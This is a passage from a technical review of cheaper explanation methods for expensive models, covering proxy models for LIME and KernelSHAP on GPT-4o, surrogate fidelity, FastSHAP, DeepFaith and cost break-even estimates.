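| Multiple choice | 4.8 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
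| Written answers | 12.4 | 25.3 | 14.7 | 27.8 |

The paper's headline saving of 90.5% matches the average for proxies run locally, which the calculation counts as free. At API prices, the average saving is 87% with the best proxy and 83% with a typical proxy that passed the screening. Savings were also smaller for cheap models. For GPT-4o mini, LIME on the sentiment task became only 3.1 times cheaper at API prices.

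Disagreement between the models limits the savings. If they give different answers on a fifth of the inputs, the user pays full price for that fifth, so even a free proxy can't make the task more than five times cheaper. This is why multiple choice has the smallest savings.

The saving reported for written answers looks too large. Cutting the cost by a factor of 25.3 leaves enough money for about eight direct explanations out of 200, and these have to cover both the screening and every disagreement. A small model is unlikely to write the same answer as GPT-4o to more than 96% of factual questions. Liu and colleagues probably used a looser standard of agreement for this task or left out the second check.

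Of the proxies that passed the first check, 94% to 100% kept 90% of the fidelity over the whole dataset, depending on the task and method. The check found 76% to 80% of the adequate proxies for LIME and 96% to 97% for KernelSHAP. Missing an adequate proxy matters less than passing a bad one, because the user can try another.

### What 90% fidelity means

Surrogate fidelity here is the share of masked inputs on which a surrogate predicts GPT-4o's answer, and it does not measure deletion faithfulness. On the sentiment task, surrogates fitted to Qwen 2.5 7B predicted GPT-4o's answers on 89.6% of masked inputs, compared with 91.7% for surrogates fitted to GPT-4o itself. On multiple choice, the figures were 80.8% and 88.0%.

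The multiple-choice comparison favours the proxy because the proxy's score covers only questions on which the two models agreed, while GPT-4o's covers all of them. Questions on which models agree seem easier to explain. In high-school chemistry, KernelSHAP explanations from Qwen 2.5 0.5B scored 51.2% on all questions but 73.4% on the agreed ones, higher than the 71.4% for GPT-4o's own explanations. The first check avoids this problem by comparing both explanations on the same inputs.

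These accuracies also need a baseline. Suppose GPT-4o keeps its original answer on 85% of masked inputs and its own surrogate is right on 92%, which makes the pass mark 82.8%. A surrogate that gives every unit zero weight and always predicts the original answer would be right on 85%, so it would pass without explaining anything. Burger's target-model skill would reveal this, because it compares a surrogate with a constant prediction.

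An earlier version of the work did measure deletion faithfulness for written answers. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Budget-Friendly Model-Agnostic Explanation Generation for Large Language Models*, found that explanations from Qwen 2.5 0.5B had an AOPC 12.5% higher than GPT-4o's own. It would be surprising if the smallest model in the study gave the best account of what GPT-4o relied on. Removing the main nouns from a short question would change almost any model's answer, so an explanation can score well on this test without capturing anything specific to GPT-4o.

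### Shortening prompts and removing bad examples

Two further experiments tested the explanations on GPT-4o itself. In the first, Liu and colleagues removed worked examples from a prompt, starting with the least important, as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original performance. Averaged over eight tasks, they could remove 55% of the examples using explanations from a proxy, 60% using explanations from GPT-4o, and 46% by removing examples at random. Two existing methods for compressing prompts removed about 50%.

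The paper reports that the proxies' explanations reach 91.3% of the performance of GPT-4o's own explanations. Random removal reaches about 75% on the same measure, so the proxies achieved roughly two thirds of the improvement over random removal that GPT-4o's own explanations did.

In the second experiment, the researchers added misleading examples to the prompt until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then removed every example with a negative score.

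| Task | Random removal | Proxy explanations | GPT-4o's own explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 87.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| Completing a passage (HellaSwag) | 88.4% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 79.6% | 90.7% | 91.5% |

The proxies did almost as well as GPT-4o here, perhaps because an example with a wrong answer misleads most models. This is good evidence that proxies can find bad examples in a prompt, but weaker evidence that they can find which words influenced a single answer.

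### When models agree for different reasons

For example, a proxy might classify masked versions of the sentence "The acting is superb and the plot is gripping" as positive only when "superb" is visible, while the expensive model does so only when "gripping" is visible. Both models classify the full sentence as positive, so it passes the second check. The proxy's explanation would rank "superb" first, but removing that word would not change the expensive model's classification.

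The first check could catch this if it happened often, because with masks that keep each word half the time, the proxy's surrogate would predict the expensive model's answer correctly only 50% of the time on these inputs. But the check uses average fidelity across all inputs. If the expensive model's own explanations had a fidelity of 92% and the proxy's matched them on all other inputs, the proxy's explanations could be completely wrong for about one input in five and still pass.

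In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared how closely models agree on answers with how closely they agree on reasons. They gave 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, and removed one sentence at a time. For each pair of models, they computed $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's values that a linear function of the other's explains. The median $r^2$ was 0.718 for how strongly the models favoured "yes" or "no", and 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences. For pairs with one open and one closed model, the medians were 0.669 and 0.404. In every pair, $r^2$ was lower for the effects than for the answers.

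The gap narrowed when Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by correct answer, and it reversed when both models were right. This gives only limited support to a same-answer check, because the gap can also close when agreement on the answers falls. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, $r^2$ for the answers was 0.66 over all questions but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups, because much of the original agreement came from both models distinguishing "yes" questions from "no" questions.

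The open models' attention patterns predicted almost none of the effects of removing sentences, even though the patterns were very similar between models, with a median $r^2$ of up to 0.90.

These results do not contradict those of Liu and colleagues, because a surrogate can predict most of another model's answers while getting the effect sizes wrong. Removing one sentence at a time also misses interchangeable sentences, so LIME or KernelSHAP explanations might transfer better or worse.

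All the models in the two studies date from 2024 and 2025. Chlenski and colleagues left out Claude and GPT-5 because neither returns log probabilities. Liu and colleagues expect proxies to match less well on tasks that require complex reasoning, and their own chemistry results point that way. Without the same-answer check, LIME explanations from Qwen 2.5 7B predicted GPT-4o's answers on 58.6% of masked inputs, compared with 80.4% for GPT-4o's own explanations.

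Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, rely on the proxy even more heavily. They query the closed model once to get its answer, then mask parts of the question and measure the probability a small open model assigns to that answer. On 50 questions, their explanations matched the words people had marked as important better than those of an earlier method, which queried GPT-4o mini for every mask. The area under the ROC curve was 0.563, compared with 0.431 for the earlier method and 0.5 for random guessing. But agreement with people does not show that the explanations identify the words GPT-4o mini relied on. The closed model supplies only the answer, so the explanation describes why that answer is likely under the small model.

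A user can test a proxy's explanation by computing a deletion curve on the expensive model. A curve with 20 steps takes 21 queries and costs about four cents at the GPT-4o prices above, compared with two dollars for a full explanation. It would show that removing "superb" does not change the expensive model's output.

### FastSHAP: training a network to explain

A proxy still needs a new set of queries for every input. The alternative is to train a separate network that returns an input's scores in one step, as Ra-NEM does. Training takes a lot of computation, but each explanation afterwards takes almost none.

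Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train such a network to output Shapley values. Generating true Shapley values as training data would take far too many queries, so they use KernelSHAP's regression as the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\Bigl[\bigl(f(\tilde{x}) - f(\tilde{x}_0) - \sum_{i} z_i\,\phi_i(x;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i(x;\theta)$ is the network's score for unit $i$, $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters, $f(\tilde{x})$ is the output on the masked input, and $f(\tilde{x}_0)$ is the output with everything masked. Each training step picks an input and a mask, adds up the scores of the visible units, and compares the total with how much those units raised the output. KernelSHAP fits the scores separately for each input, whereas FastSHAP trains one network for all inputs. With enough data, a flexible enough network and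 scores that add up to the right total, the optimal network outputs the exact Shapley values. On three tabular datasets, standard KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 queries per explanation to match the trained network's accuracy.

By default, FastSHAP queries a separate network on masked inputs instead of the black box. Jethani and colleagues first train this network to predict, from a masked input, the black box's output for the full input, which takes only one black-box query per training input. However, the network can learn to infer missing information from correlated features, so the explanation may give credit to features that the black box ignores, as POMELO's explanations can.

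On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, FastSHAP had a deletion area of 0.42, compared with 0.64 for KernelSHAP and 0.52 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the areas were 0.51, 0.68 and 0.52, respectively. The deletion curves plot the accuracy of a separate network trained on masked images, so, as with ROAR, they measure the original classifier only indirectly.

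### DeepFaith: learning from other explanations

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) train their network on explanations from existing methods. For ImageNet, they ran 14 methods on 20,000 photographs, dropped near-duplicates, and kept only explanations that passed a threshold on each of ten faithfulness metrics, including deletion and insertion. The network first learns to imitate these explanations. Training then gradually shifts to a second objective, which rewards scores that correlate with the drop in output from removing groups of units.

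DeepFaith had the best or joint best average rank over the ten metrics for all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The comparison was hardly fair to LIME and KernelSHAP, because Guo and colleagues gave each of them only ten samples per explanation, for images with 196 patches. Even so, KernelSHAP had a better (lower) deletion score than DeepFaith for one classifier of retinal scans (0.314 compared with 0.356).

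They also argue that a single explanation can be the best on all ten metrics. Their proof requires that if one group of units has a higher total score than another, removing it lowers the output at least as much. No such scores exist for the four-unit model $3AC + B + 0.5D$. Removing C lowers the output by 3 and removing B lowers it by 1, so C must have the higher score. But removing A and B lowers it by 4, while removing A and C lowers it by 3, so B must have the higher score. The argument therefore fails for models with this kind of interaction.

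### How many explanations justify the training

If training takes time $T$, a direct explanation takes $t_{\text{direct}}$ and the trained network takes $t_{\text{trained}}$, training pays off after

$$n^* = \frac{T}{t_{\text{direct}} - t_{\text{trained}}}$$

explanations. On CIFAR-10, FastSHAP took 693.57 minutes to train. KernelSHAP took 453.69 minutes to explain 1,000 images and FastSHAP took 0.04, so the break-even point is about 1,530 images. On Imagenette, where training was faster and KernelSHAP slower, it is about 135. Someone with access to the model's internals could use Grad-CAM instead, which explained 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in 0.38 minutes. Against Grad-CAM, FastSHAP would need about two million images to make up for its training time.

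DeepFaith's break-even point depends heavily on what it is compared with. To explain DeiT, an image classifier, DeepFaith takes 3.1 milliseconds per ImageNet photograph, and LIME with ten samples takes 121. Guo and colleagues list running times for nine of the 14 methods that supplied DeepFaith's training data, and these add up to 0.57 seconds per photograph, or 3.2 hours for 20,000. DeepFaith would have to produce about 97,000 explanations to recover those 3.2 hours, or about 950 if LIME used 1,000 samples and took 100 times as long. Neither figure includes the time needed to score the explanations on ten metrics or train the network.

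For a commercial language model, queries are the main cost. The following comparison assumes 1,000 queries per direct explanation at 0.2 cents each, as in the GPT-4o example. The proxy is Qwen 2.5 7B at API prices. Screening uses all 50 inputs, and the proxy then matches GPT-4o on 90% of inputs, so each further explanation costs about 25 cents on average. Training the network on 10,000 inputs, with 32 masked versions of each, takes 320,000 queries. The comparison leaves out the cost of computing time and labour.

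| Number of explanations | Direct | Proxy with screening | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $100 | $100 | $640 |
| 1,000 | $2,000 | $340 | $640 |
| 10,000 | $20,000 | $2,600 | $640 |

On these assumptions, the trained network becomes cheaper than direct explanations after 320 inputs and cheaper than the proxy after about 2,200. The number of training queries is the least certain assumption. Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on tables and images, and Guo and colleagues' text experiments used small classifiers, so a network that explains a large language model's responses to long prompts might need many more training queries. The trained network also works for only one version of the model. If the provider replaces the model after 1,000 explanations, the user has to retrain the network before it has become cheaper than the proxy.
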